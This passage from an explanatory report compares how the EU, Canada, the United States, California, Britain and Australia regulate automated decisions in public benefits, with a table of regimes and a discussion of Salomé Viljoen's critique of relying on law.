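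These steps have come much faster than anything the act has yet produced for benefit claimants. One regulator with its own staff is dealing with a handful of large companies, while benefits software will mostly be overseen by 27 sets of national authorities, some of which were set up late. A contractor that builds an eligibility assistant on a general-purpose model might get better documentation because of the Commission's work, but these rules don't entitle a claimant to demand anything from the model's developer.

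### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019, and federal departments had to comply from April 2020. It covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them, including programs with fixed rules, so it would cover a Canadian system like Robodebt. It binds departments but not their contractors, although departments must secure access to the software they buy. The Treasury Board, which manages the federal administration, oversees the directive and has amended it several times, most recently in 2025.

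Before using a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels, and the department's duties increase with the level. Software may decide alone at levels 1 and 2, but a person must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. At every level, the department must publish the assessment and tell people how they can challenge a decision. It must also give them a fuller explanation at the higher levels.

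If a department's plans for reducing harm earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool lowers the risk score by 15%. A system with a raw score of 54% would then drop from level 3, which covers 51% to 75%, to level 2, with a score of about 46%. The department that wants to automate the decision answers the questions, and its answers determine whether a human has to be involved.

The directive is an internal instruction. A department that ignores it may have to answer to the Treasury Board, but a claimant cannot sue simply because an assessment is missing, though a court might consider the omission when deciding whether the department acted fairly. In April 2024 the Canadian Press reported that departments had published 18 assessments, while a database compiled by university researchers listed 303 uses of AI and automation by public bodies in Canada. The figures are not directly comparable,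 because the database also included provinces, police forces, older systems and tools that make no decisions about people. Even so, 18 assessments in four years is few for a federal government. In late 2025 the government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems.

### The United States: a memorandum and an empty inventory

No general federal statute governs automated decisions in the United States, so claimants depend on constitutional due process and the rules of each programme. Federal agencies are also subject to memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes decisions on federal benefits and the detection of benefit fraud.

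Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for such systems or stop using them. They must test a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train staff, and give affected people access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 and dropped its requirement that agencies notify people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. An appeal is much less useful to people who do not know that a computer error affected them, as many in Michigan discovered.

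An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede the agency's work. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. Under the 2024 memorandum, OMB gave agencies up to an extra year for just over 200 uses that affected people's rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with AI inventories had submitted incomplete or inaccurate information.

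The memorandum's biggest limit for this subject is that it would not have applied to the state systems in Michigan, Tennessee, Colorado or Arkansas, because states run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food stamps.

A 2023 California law required the state's technology department to list every "high-risk automated decision system" in state government, with the data each one uses and how people can contest its results. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies, and CalMatters reported in 2025 that they had declared no such systems.

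This is hard to believe, because California's prisons score inmates on their risk of reoffending, and its unemployment agency had used Fraud Detect, the program behind its mass suspension of claims early in the pandemic. The law covers systems that assist or replace "discretionary" decisions, but an agency can say that its staff still decide or that a fraud check involves no discretion. The inventory law gives individuals no rights, so claimants cannot use it to challenge that reading, and the technology department relied on what agencies told it.

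### Britain's register and its new rule on automated decisions

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record describes what the tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how staff supervise it. The requirement is government policy without statutory backing, and departments face no penalty for leaving a tool out.

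In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since the standard became compulsory. Departments published a batch of records within weeks. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, which it thought far too few. Publicity may therefore have some of the effect of a sanction, at least while newspapers are covering the issue.

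Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on any lawful basis, unless they use sensitive data such as health records, for which the older restrictions largely remain. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act defines a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

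Supporters can argue that this replaces a prohibition full of exceptions with safeguards that people will use. The new definition should also make it harder to defend human sign-off without real review. But organisations previously needed a specific justification before automating a decision, whereas now the burden is on the person affected to object afterwards. Michigan's appeal rate suggests that most people will not object. Disability benefits are a partial exception to the change, because those decisions depend on health data.

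### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's royal commission into the Robodebt scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with clear routes to review and plain-language explanations, and a body with the power to audit the systems. The government accepted this in principle in November 2023 and published a consultation paper a year later, but the framework had not become law by the end of 2025.

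Other reforms moved faster, and a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. If that rule had existed in 2017, Terry Carney's rulings on averaged income would have been public, and other claimants' lawyers could have cited them.

A privacy amendment that became law in December 2024 takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require federal agencies and larger businesses to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs, whether simple programs or AI, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The amendment requires only a general statement on a website, not individual notice to the person who receives a decision.

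In 2022 parliament changed the rules for jobseekers so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, the kind of safeguard that critics of Robodebt wanted. The software went on cancelling payments without this step. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that 964 people had lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

### The regimes compared

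| Regime | Who is bound | What triggers it | What the person can demand | Who enforces it | Compliance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller, usually the agency | A significant decision made solely by software | An explanation; human review and a chance to contest, subject to national law | Data protection authorities and courts | Uneven; some large fines, and a ruling that Vienna would not enforce |
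| AI Act, high-risk rules | Developer and agency | AI on the act's list, including benefits | An explanation; a complaint to the regulator | National regulators | None to measure before December 2027 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | Supplying a model in the EU | Nothing directly | European Commission | Questions to two companies; investigations reportedly planned |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Software that makes or supports an administrative decision | An explanation and a route of challenge | Treasury Board | 18 assessments published by April 2024 |
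| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | OMB and the agency itself | Waivers allowed; earlier inventories unreliable |
| California's inventory | State technology department | High-risk systems in state agencies | Nothing | Legislature, through reports | No systems declared |
| UK transparency standard | Central government departments | Tools that influence decisions about the public | Nothing beyond the published record | Government itself | 33 records by January 2025 |
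| UK Act of 2025 | Controller, usually the agency | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Data protection regulator and courts | Too recent to judge |
| Australia's privacy amendment | Federal agencies and larger businesses | Significant decisions made or assisted by software | A general statement in a privacy policy | Information Commissioner | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

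The low figures in the last column mostly come from regimes in which agencies report on themselves to another part of the same government. They suggest that a mandatory register achieves little if no one notices what is missing from it. They don't prove that outside enforcement would have done better, because hardly anyone has counted how often agencies break the GDPR.

### Viljoen's argument about law

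In *Technology Ethics in Action*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen examines what she calls the "lawfulness response", the view that technology companies need regulation instead of ethical principles. She doubts that law is as different from ethics as supporters of this view believe. Companies can use law as they use ethics, giving up a less important practice to protect a profitable one. After a series of scandals in 2017, Uber hired a former US attorney general to investigate its workplace culture, replaced its chief executive and promised to obey the law. But it kept the low pay and pricing methods that its drivers had complained about, which were largely legal.

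Viljoen thinks law has shaped the industry all along, through contracts, property rights and trade secrets, so people who call for regulation are wrong to blame the harm on an absence of law. She thinks they are also wrong to assume that a law, once passed, expresses what the public wants. She reports that Amazon increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over four years before the state passed a privacy bill that the company had drafted. She writes that companies in Europe used the GDPR's consent rules to bring back technologies that had been banned there, while underfunded regulators struggled to build cases against them. She acknowledges that enforcement had picked up by 2021.

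Her argument also fits government algorithms well, though her examples are about companies. A statute set Michigan's fourfold penalty. Dutch judges read the childcare law as requiring families to repay everything. Trade secret law kept Houston's teachers from checking their scores, and immunity protected Michigan's supervisors.

Australia is perhaps the clearest case. For years Centrelink calculated payments and debts using another unlawful method of dividing up people's earnings, known as income apportionment. In late 2025 parliament retrospectively made the method lawful and offered the people affected payments of up to A$600.

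Viljoen still expects law to play a central part in any reform, but wants people to ask what a particular law would achieve and for whom. That is a good test for the regimes described here, because a valid inventory law can still produce an empty list.

A court can compel a government to act, whereas an ethics board can only advise it. SyRI was a Dutch national system that combined data from many government databases to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind it. The court found that the system was too opaque and had too few safeguards to justify its intrusion into people's private lives. The government did not appeal, and the system ended. Two years later, Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check on similar grounds, but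 the council could only give advice, and the city carried on with the system.

Parliament had passed the SyRI law without much difficulty, so Viljoen is right that legislation was part of the problem. But the claimants could bring the state before a court with the power to apply a higher law, the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. That power made even such a general principle enforceable. Bringing the case took organisations with lawyers. A single claimant may have the same rights and still end up like the Austrian phone customer, who won a judgment that the city would not carry out.
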